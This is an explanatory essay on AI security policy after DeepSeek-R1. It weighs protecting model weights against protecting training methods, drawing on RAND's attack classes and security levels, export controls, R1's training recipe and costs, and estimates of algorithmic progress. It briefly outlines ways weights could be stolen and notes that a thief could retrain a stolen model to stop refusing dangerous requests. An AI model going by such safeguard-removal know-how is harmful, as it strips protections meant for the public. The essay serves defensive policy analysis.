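# Protecting AI Training Methods or Model Weights: The Security Debate After DeepSeek-R1

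## What AI developers have to protect, and why weights came first

A rival or a foreign intelligence service might want to steal an AI company's finished advanced models or its knowledge of how to make them. People who work on AI security have argued about which needs more protection since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones. The answer matters because measures that keep a huge model file from leaving a data center do very little to stop an engineer from describing a technique to a friend.

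### What goes into a model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the text a user types in. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the model a passage of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the developer stops and saves the weights. The saved file is the product, and anyone who has it and enough chips can run the model.

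Making the file takes compute, data and methods. Compute means both the calculation needed to train or run a model and the chips that perform it. Data is the text, code and images that the model learns from. Methods include algorithmic insights, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines as novel techniques, methods or pieces of design know-how that materially improve an AI system. Its examples include the transformer (the basic design behind today's language models) and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the answers those people prefer. An insight is an algorithmic secret as long as a developer keeps it confidential.

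A training recipe is broader, covering all the choices behind a particular model: the data, the architecture (the structure of the calculation that uses the weights), the stages of training, the rewards and the settings. Most recipes probably contain a few secrets and a lot that is common knowledge in the field.

Developers also differ in what they do with a finished model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so guarding copies is pointless. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers send queries over the internet. Developers may already use an unreleased model internally, but they have not offered it to the public.

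### One file, or knowledge in many places

The weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, take up terabytes and sit on servers that the developer can list. Their size helps the defender. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from those servers to one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte takes a million seconds, or more than eleven days, and somebody may notice. At the same rate, copying two pages of notes on a training technique, perhaps five kilobytes, takes five thousandths of a second.

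The notes don't even have to cross the network. An insight can be in source code, a design document, a chat message and several people's memories at the same time. Experts at a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

Access to weights is also much easier to restrict than access to methods. Most people who work with a model can do their jobs by sending it queries, without reading the weights, so a developer can, at least in principle, shrink the group able to copy them without stopping work. But researchers who want to improve the architecture, and engineers who want to make it run faster, have to know what the architecture is.

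Stolen weights work as soon as the thief has chips to run them on. A stolen insight is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it, but that person can use it again in every later model.

### RAND's case for weights

In May 2024, the American research organization RAND (2024) published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how attackers might steal a frontier model and what it would take to stop them. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had already leaked permanently.

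RAND concentrated on weights partly because of their value. The file combines everything that went into it, including the data, the methods and, for OpenAI's GPT-4, thousands of years of processor time. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the file avoids that work and expense, but still has to pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The thief also needs to know the architecture, but might infer it from the weights. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the study's lead author added that theft also removes the developer's safeguards. Nobody monitors the queries of a thief who runs the model privately, and further training can stop the model from refusing dangerous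 requests.

The rest of RAND's reasoning was about which assets are feasible to protect. An architecture is a small piece of information that many employees need. Training data often comes from public sources or commercial vendors, so the developer doesn't fully control it. Weights are large, and the developer can put them behind interfaces that resist copying. This is a good argument for securing weights first, but it is no reason to think that methods are worth less, and RAND didn't claim that they were. RAND called the confidentiality of architecture, data and source code crucial, but left it outside the study's scope.

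The value argument also depends on which harm one has in mind. Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation overtakes it. Nevo thought this was relevant to competition between countries, although a theft might still gain the thief years. But Nevo was most concerned about misuse, and a better model doesn't stop someone from doing something terrible with a stolen one. The case for putting weights first is therefore somewhat weaker for a reader who cares mainly about America's lead over China.

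RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies to find out how a theft might happen, and compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Most had succeeded against real systems. Many are mundane, such as outdated software, a password that an employee gives away, or a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. Others involve bribing staff, placing a spy in a job, compromising a supplier, or reading a computer's electromagnetic emissions. The most extreme are armed break-ins and military takeover. The list also includes distillation, which requires no access to the weights because it trains one model on the outputs of another.

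Experts broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example. Suppose that 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98% sure that each one is trustworthy. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. This overstates the risk somewhat, because it assumes that each employee's trustworthiness is independent of the others' and that anyone untrustworthy will steal the weights. Still, it explains why some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to the low tens of people. Others thought this was neither necessary nor feasible.

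RAND then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined a security level to match each. The 2024 study called these levels SL1 to SL5, but RAND now calls them weight security levels (WSLs) to distinguish them from its newer scale for insights. The figures describe a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers | Level that should stop them |
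|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | WSL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | WSL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | WSL3 |
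| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | WSL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | WSL5 |

States can do more than the budgets imply, because a state that has already built its hacking tools and its network of agents can reuse them at little extra cost. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

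WSL1 and WSL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication, encryption and keeping weights off employees' own machines. WSL2 doesn't cover insiders. At WSL3 the developer must assume an attacker may be on staff, so people can access the weights only through restricted software, and the company runs a program to detect insider threats. WSL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, along with confidential computing, which protects weights while the chips are using them. At WSL5 the stored weights are kept on a network with no outside connection. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve WSL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

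All of this rests on expert judgment. Experts largely agreed about amateurs and ordinary criminals, where the stakes are lowest, but disagreed deeply about states. Some thought the WSL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### Weights in American export policy

The US government also singled out weights. On January 13, 2025, a week before R1 came out, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI Diffusion rule. Much of the rule dealt with chips, but it also added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models with both civilian and military uses. *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, describes this as the first export control on model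 weights.

A company would have needed government authorization to send closed weights abroad if the model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, and 10,000 such chips, all running perfectly, would need about 116 days.

Published weights were exempt. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* traces the exemption partly to the backlash against SB 1047, a California bill covering open models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. A simpler reason is that a license requirement does little to control a file that anyone can download.

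The weight control never had any practical effect. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, found that the rule was still legally in force on May 12, 2026.

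The AI Diffusion Rule appears to have been repealed. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter from December, reports a formal repeal that exempts US-headquartered firms in five countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a matching exemption in a chip rule that took effect on November 19, so that rule very likely contained the repeal. If the repeal covers the whole framework, it also removed the control on model weights.

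According to Steptoe, the administration complained that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Neither complaint implies that the administration had changed its mind about protecting weights, or that methods deserve more protection than weights. GAO lists new provisions in the original rule for weights and chips, but none for training methods.

### An older argument for guarding methods

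Some people had ranked methods above weights well before R1. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, might arrive by 2027. Aschenbrenner named two key assets, model weights and algorithmic secrets, and thought protecting the secrets was more urgent.

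Aschenbrenner argued that AI labs needed strong security for their methods years before they needed equally strong security for weights. Stealing GPT-4's weights would not help China much, he argued, because the weights that really matter are those of an AGI that nobody had built yet. But the labs were already working on the methods for building it. He also thought that work on weight security couldn't wait, because it requires new hardware and redesigned data centers, which take years.

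Aschenbrenner also estimated the value of the secrets. The essay's baseline is that better methods make compute about half an order of magnitude, or roughly 3.2 times, more efficient each year. At that rate, a country that stole two to four years' worth of secrets would gain as much as it would from a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. For comparison, he guessed that American chip controls raised China's compute costs about threefold.

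Some methods might be necessary for further progress, an advantage that no multiplier captures. Aschenbrenner expected developers to run out of useful internet text, after which adding chips to the old approach would stop helping. The labs were trying to get past this "data wall" with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and synthetic data (training material that models generate). He thought a country without the solution would be stuck however many chips it had. Earlier breakthroughs had mostly been published, but the leading labs had stopped publishing, so he expected their lead to grow unless the secrets leaked.

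Leaks looked likely because, by Aschenbrenner's account, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets with almost no background checks, employees discussed their work at San Francisco parties, and passers-by could look in through office windows. But he was fairly optimistic about fixing this. He thought that perhaps only dozens of people at a lab need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, and he noted that quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

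The timing argument does not depend on the 2027 date, because developers must work out a method before they can train a model with it. The estimate of 10 to 100 times is shakier. It includes years of future progress as American secrets, and the advantage would be that large only if Chinese labs found little of that progress themselves. If a Chinese lab independently found methods worth a factor of 30 out of the 100, stealing the rest would gain it only a factor of about 3. Most of the estimate depends on Aschenbrenner's expectation that American labs would be years ahead by default.

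Even so, Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of weights. In his scenario, China steals a model that can do AI research by itself, just as such models are about to speed up progress dramatically, and uses it to catch up at once.

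## What DeepSeek-R1 showed, and the argument drawn from it

Aschenbrenner's case for guarding methods was largely a forecast, but seven months later people had a real example to argue about. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had shown its own reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but had explained little about how it worked. Many observers assumed that OpenAI was years ahead of any foreign competitor, according to *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* (Ball, 2025). Four months after OpenAI showed o1, DeepSeek had roughly matched it on several difficult tests, and it gave away both the weights and a description of the method. On January 27, shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%.

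### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1*, posted as a preprint in January 2025. *Nature* published a fuller, peer-reviewed version in September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

DeepSeek built R1 from V3-Base, a general language model from December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, sends each token through a few specialized parts of the network, which saves a lot of computation. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The model could then continue a passage, but DeepSeek had not yet trained it to answer questions or follow instructions.

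Developers usually teach this by showing the model worked examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek skipped it in an experiment called R1-Zero, on the theory that human examples might stop the model from finding better ways to reason. It went straight to reinforcement learning, repeating four steps:

1. A program gives the model a question with a checkable answer, such as a math problem or a programming puzzle, and tells it to write its reasoning first and its answer second.
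2. The model writes 16 separate attempts.
3. Another program scores each attempt. It compares a math answer with the known solution, or runs the code against a set of tests. It also checks that the reasoning and the answer are in the right places.
4. The training software compares the 16 scores and adjusts the weights so that the better attempts become more likely.

DeepSeek calls the rule for the last step group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how much the scores vary). Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and the score counts only correctness, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all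 get zero, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. So the method needs a base model that already solves hard problems now and then.

GRPO mainly saves money by omitting a second model. The older algorithm it simplifies, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually trains that model, which is similar in size to the first, to predict the scores. In DeepSeek's own comparison on math problems, PPO did nearly as well after careful tuning.

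R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million in total. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers got much longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek gave it no examples of checking its own work during this training. But its base model, V3-Base, had already been trained on a lot of math and code from the web, including worked reasoning, so reinforcement learning probably strengthened existing behavior.

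R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and was poor at general writing. To make R1, DeepSeek collected correct answers from R1-Zero, had people and V3 rewrite them in a more readable style, and fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand of them. It then ran reinforcement learning again, adding a reward for staying in one language. The resulting model produced most of a set of about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems and the rest tasks such as writing and factual questions. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on this set and finished with another round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

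| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| Aider (code editing) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

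R1 was about level with o1 in math and contest programming, but well behind in factual knowledge. DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. R1's math results don't seem to come from memorized test questions. On the 2025 AIME, which was held after R1 was trained, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 80%.

The simplest part of the training procedure produced most of R1's math ability. R1-Zero, which was trained with that part alone, scored within two points of R1 on the AIME. The later stages mainly improved the model's programming and made it pleasant to talk to.

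### What DeepSeek released and what it kept

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 along with six smaller models. It made the smaller ones by distillation, fine-tuning open models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 examples. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that the license lets anyone use R1 freely and build on it, and that DeepSeek shared more about the training than developers usually do.

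DeepSeek did not release the training data. The paper gives the size and type of each dataset used for reinforcement learning, such as 26,000 math problems and 17,000 programming contest questions, but anyone repeating the work has to find the data elsewhere.

DeepSeek also wrote two paragraphs about approaches that had failed. One approach was to grade every intermediate step of the reasoning, and the other was a search procedure inspired by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. DeepSeek cautioned that others might still get these to work, but a competitor who reads the two paragraphs may avoid months of experiments. Companies have little commercial reason to publish such failures.

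Withholding the data doesn't seem to have protected the basic method for long. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, from March 31, 2025, ten weeks after R1, as a fully open replication of reinforcement learning on a base model, with its data included. It also describes Alibaba's Qwen 3, whose research report came out in May, as a similar recipe applied to new models. Copying the procedure is easier than matching R1's scores, because the scores also depend on the base model.

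### What R1 cost

The $5.6 million figure that frightened investors was for training V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying V3's 2.788 million chip-hours of training by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and said explicitly that it left out earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek published the cost of training R1 only with the *Nature* version of the R1 paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprinted *Nature* news story, gives that cost as $294,000 on top of the cost of V3.

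There are only outside estimates of DeepSeek's total spending. The best known is in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry.

| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $5.6 million | Chip rental for V3's final training, at $2 an hour | Earlier research, trial runs, staff, the price of buying chips |
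| $294,000 | Chip rental for R1-Zero, R1 and the examples made between them, at the same rate | V3 itself, tests on a smaller model, staff |
| Over $500 million (outside estimate) | Chips bought over the company's history | Other hardware, running costs, staff |
| About $1.6 billion (outside estimate) | All servers | About $944 million to operate them |

The figures in the last two rows are rough. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, a summary of the same analysis, puts the servers at about $1.3 billion. DeepSeek also shares its chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded it, which uses some of them for trading. Still, people who compared DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend were comparing the cost of one training run with the spending of a whole business.

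V3's cost wasn't surprisingly low. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* estimates that, given the usual pace of improvement, the final training run for a GPT-4-level model should have cost around $3 million by then.

R1's reasoning training took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 needed. A company that had a strong base model and knew the method could therefore add o1-style reasoning for a few hundred thousand dollars. More than anything else about R1, this low cost makes knowing the method look valuable.

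### The argument for guarding methods first

R1 suggests an argument for changing what AI companies protect:

1. Anyone can download a model close to the best ones, so a thief gains little by stealing comparable weights.
2. DeepSeek caught up with fewer chips because it had good methods.
3. America's lead therefore lies mainly in methods and in the people who develop them.
4. Companies and governments should therefore protect methods and people before weights.

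Before R1 existed, Aschenbrenner had argued on other grounds that protecting methods should come first. Several people who wrote about R1 accepted parts of the argument without drawing its conclusion. Ball stressed that the algorithms behind reasoning models are just lines of code, and that a company doesn't need massive compute to get started with them. But he also said that discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized". On that view, a company can keep its methods secret, but a good team in Hangzhou will discover much the same methods a few months later.

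The point about free weights applies only to models up to R1's level. When R1 came out, OpenAI had already announced o3, which Patel and colleagues considered significantly more capable than either o1 or R1. Nobody could download o3, so its weights were just as worth stealing as before R1's release. RAND's case for weight security was about frontier models like o3, and the leading companies' unreleased models may be even further ahead.

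The first premise also gives no reason to protect methods rather than weights. DeepSeek released a working recipe along with the model, which made OpenAI's method for o1 less worth stealing too. In late January 2025, the things still worth stealing from OpenAI were the weights and methods that DeepSeek didn't have.

The claim that DeepSeek caught up through good methods is mostly right. V3 included several engineering advances. One of them compresses the model's memory of the conversation so far, reducing it by about 93% per query, according to Patel and colleagues. They expected Western companies to copy almost immediately any improvement that DeepSeek published.

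But they also thought that R1 came out when catching up was relatively easy. Reasoning training was new, and small amounts of compute still produced large gains. Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1, and hardly anyone noticed. Patel and colleagues expected the gaps between companies to lengthen as this kind of training grew more expensive. So a rival today may need longer to catch up than the four months R1 took.

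### How DeepSeek caught up

R1 supports stronger secrecy only if secrecy would have slowed DeepSeek down, and that depends on where its methods came from.

DeepSeek may have worked out the training methods on its own. Ball thought the idea behind o1 was relatively simple: take a good base model, reward it for right answers to hard problems, and let it write at length. When OpenAI announced o1, it publicly revealed that something like this worked, which was a valuable hint. DeepSeek had also been making progress on mathematical reasoning since early 2024, according to Just Security, and its researchers proposed GRPO that year.

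As further evidence, DeepSeek cites an experiment in which it applied its reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small math model that Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1. DeepSeek's version scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. The base model couldn't have picked up its reasoning from o1, which wasn't out yet, so this is good evidence that the method works without copied reasoning. The result doesn't show who had the idea first, however, and *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't make clear whether DeepSeek ran the experiment before o1's launch or only chose a model released before it.

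Published research explains much of the rest. Google researchers published the transformer and the paper that popularized asking models to reason step by step, and OpenAI researchers published PPO in 2017. DeepSeek built on all of this work and cited it. American companies have since become more secretive, but their earlier papers are still public.

Distillation is the most contested explanation. According to Scientific American, media reports in January 2025 suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. Patel and colleagues also wrote that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, but they gave no reason in the free part of their article. Ball thought there was a strong chance that DeepSeek had trained V3 on OpenAI outputs, because V3 often described itself as an OpenAI model.

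DeepSeek admits part of this. It says V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models. It denies deliberately adding such text in the last phase of V3-Base's training, and it told the *Nature* referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models.

V3's tendency to identify itself as an OpenAI model is consistent with both accounts, because a model could pick that up from ChatGPT transcripts on the web. Attempts to replicate the work are better evidence. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told *Nature* that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI examples, but other laboratories' attempts suggested to him that the recipe was good enough without them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found DeepSeek's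 denial as convincing as one could expect from any publication. So OpenAI's outputs probably helped V3 somewhat, whether by accident or on purpose, but the case that R1's reasoning came from o1 looks weak.

Even deliberate distillation would not mean that OpenAI had leaked a secret. A customer who distills a model breaks the terms of service, but uses the same access as every other customer. Neither background checks on researchers nor tighter security on the servers that store the weights would stop this. The company would have to monitor how customers use the model.

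High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the first export rules in 2022. The H800 computes as fast as the restricted H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, and Nvidia could legally sell it to China until October 2023. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed this. If it had H100s, somebody probably smuggled them or bought them through another country. But V3's reported training run used 2,048 H800s and R1's used 512, so neither run required smuggled chips. The extra chips would have mattered more for the experiments that came before those runs.

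None of these explanations requires the theft of a confidential method. Theft remains possible, since a company would be unlikely to cite a stolen document. But it would explain little, because the recipe is simple, much of it was already public, and other people reproduced it quickly.

R1 is good evidence that training methods are valuable, but much weaker evidence that stricter secrecy at OpenAI would have kept this method from DeepSeek, and perhaps some evidence against that. The case for secrecy is stronger for methods that are harder to guess or that take thousands of expensive experiments to find.

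### The reply that compute still decides

Many AI policy specialists rejected the idea that the lead lies mainly in methods. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argue that DeepSeek's success made chips more important. A better method lets a company match earlier performance with less compute, but it also lets a company with a lot of compute reach a higher level than before. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had access to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and could apply DeepSeek's published improvements to all of them. Reasoning models also do better when they can write for longer, so chips matter after training as well. Just Security makes much the same case.

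Lin and Heim also argue that developing new methods takes compute, because researchers have to try many approaches to find one that works, and each attempt uses chips. They reject the claim that export controls backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to be more inventive. If scarcity were that helpful, they say, poor startups would be leading the field, rather than companies with more than $500 million worth of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named the embargo on high-end chips as the company's main constraint.

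DeepSeek's own experiments support part of this reply. When it first tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, their answers grew longer and more repetitive, but their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. Alibaba's 7-billion-weight model did improve, but it specialized in math. In general, the method needed a capable base model, which is expensive to train.

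But this reply doesn't make methods unimportant, because the advantages from compute and methods multiply. Suppose an American company has 10 times a rival's compute and methods that are 3 times as efficient. Its effective compute is then 30 times the rival's. If the methods leak, that lead shrinks to 10 times. Chips account for most of the lead in this example, but the company would still be foolish to give away the factor of 3.

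The reply also strengthens the case for protecting weights, although Lin and Heim write only about chips. A rival that steals weights doesn't need the compute to train the model, which it would still need if it stole only the method. More effective export controls therefore make stealing weights more attractive.

DeepSeek's tests with a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba show how useful a finished model can be to someone with modest resources. After DeepSeek trained this model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, it scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. The same model scored 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on 800,000 examples, most of which came out of R1's own training. At that size, training on examples from a stronger model worked better than using the method that had produced the stronger model. Someone who stole a model's weights could generate as many examples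 as their chips allowed, with all of the reasoning visible and nobody watching for distillation.

### Amodei on chips, weights and secrets

Both sides can quote what Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said about R1 in early 2025. He discussed it in a February interview with ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, and again in March at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank (the transcript is titled *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He had a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with companies like DeepSeek.

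Amodei thought people had badly overreacted to the price. He told the Council that the cost of producing a given level of model intelligence was falling about fourfold a year, while spending on the best models was rising about tenfold, because better models are worth more. DeepSeek was "just another data point on the cost reduction curve". He was worried that it came from a Chinese company. Until then, only three to five companies, all American, had been able to build frontier models.

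He thought DeepSeek's ability to keep up would depend on chips. He told ChinaTalk that export controls were never going to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of them. But a million chips would cost tens of billions to 100 billion dollars, and he thought controls had a better chance of stopping a purchase that large.

Amodei was talking about business when he called the availability of weights "mostly — not entirely, but mostly — a red herring". ChinaTalk's interviewer had asked how DeepSeek's decision to give its model away would affect competition, and Amodei answered that customers care about how good a model is and that somebody has to pay to run it either way. Asked next about governments, he said that he didn't want China to get a very powerful model, whether somebody stole it or released it. For weaker models, he saw no cause for concern in either case. His comments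 therefore don't support the view that weights no longer need protection.

He wanted them protected even against states. He thought the United States could lead by two years at most, and that keeping the most powerful models from foreign governments for that long would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from American counterintelligence and from the models themselves. He said that running a stolen model is fairly easy, but using it to develop the next one is substantially harder, because its original developers optimized it for their own computers.

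Amodei made the remark about methods at the March event, while listing what Anthropic had asked of the White House. On industrial espionage, he said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them, and said they might be succeeding. He didn't identify any secret or theft, or explain the figure. He also didn't want to keep every method from China, and had told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's techniques for making models safer.

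At CFR, he ranked export controls on chips first, government testing of models for national security risks second, and help against espionage third. He called the export controls the most important policy for American national security in any field.

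## What a training method is worth, and for how long

A few lines of code could be worth Amodei's $100 million. Gemini Ultra's training run reportedly cost nearly $200 million, so a trick that halved the compute for a run like that would save about $100 million, and it would save money again on the next run. A company would probably spend the full budget anyway and get a better model.

For a security decision, a training method's value is usually better measured in time than in money. A company deciding whether to guard a method, or a government worried about China, wants to know how long secrecy will keep a rival behind. That depends on how much the method helps, how fast the rival is improving, and how soon someone else has the same idea.

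### Effective compute

Researchers usually rate a training method by the compute it saves. A new method that gets the same result with a third of the compute is three times as efficient. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this efficiency. If a company trains a model with 10^25 operations, using methods three times as efficient as last year's, its effective compute is 3 × 10^25 operations relative to last year, because it would have needed that many with last year's methods to get an equally good model.

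### How fast methods improve

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), is that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, which people usually round to three. The paper used data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit a statistical model of how performance depends on a model's size, training data and date.

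*The Price of Progress* (2025) reaches about the same figure using the price of running models, which fell five- to tenfold a year for a given benchmark score. It tries to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware from that decline. In 2025, Amodei guessed about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from a research organization that tracks AI trends, collects studies whose central estimates range from threefold to 16-fold a year. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance of a figure between twofold and fiftyfold, though the author says this guess might change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from an AI safety organization, gives an even higher estimate.

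| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute needed for a fixed result in pretraining (the first, general stage of training) | About 3× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | About 3× |
| Amodei | Informal guess | About 4× |
| Epoch AI | All training, including later stages such as reasoning training | About 10× |
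| MIRI | Least compute any model has needed to reach a given level | About 60× |

These figures differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure measures the rate of catching up with existing models. A company trying to match an existing model already knows that the result is possible, and it can use other developers' published work or distill their models. Distillation makes a model look especially efficient because the usual calculation leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities for 3% of the training compute.

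Ho and colleagues also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, and therefore that nobody had a useful secret. Epoch AI calls this assumption clearly false in its essay, citing an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that it could make the estimate of progress too high or too low, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

Some of this progress also comes from datasets, which a thief couldn't memorize. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) took a public model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of them. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while the newer designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or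 a little under twice as efficient each year. RAND counts a new way of cleaning data as an algorithmic insight, but not the dataset itself. A thief who learns the cleaning method still has to collect and process the data.

Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what a frontier model needs. They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. They also think better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that compute savings don't capture.

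### The lead that a secret buys

With a rate of progress, one can work out roughly how much time a secret is worth. Suppose two companies have the same chips and the same methods, except that one has a secret that cuts the compute it needs by a factor of m. The other company's methods improve r-fold a year. After t years they are r^t times as efficient, so it reaches the leader's present position when r^t = m. Solving for t and converting to months gives:

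lead in months = 12 × ln(m) / ln(r)

Here ln is the natural logarithm.

| Saving from the secret | r = 3 | r = 4 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (m = 2) | 7.6 months | 6.0 months | 3.6 months |
| Threefold (m = 3) | 12.0 months | 9.5 months | 5.7 months |
| Tenfold (m = 10) | 25.2 months | 19.9 months | 12.0 months |

Any one training secret is worth less when everyone improves faster. Across Epoch AI's whole interval for r, a twofold saving could give a lead of about two to twelve months. At the slower pace in Patel and Han's experiments, the lead would be about 13 months. Anyone who confidently puts a value on a training secret is therefore probably more certain about r than the evidence allows.

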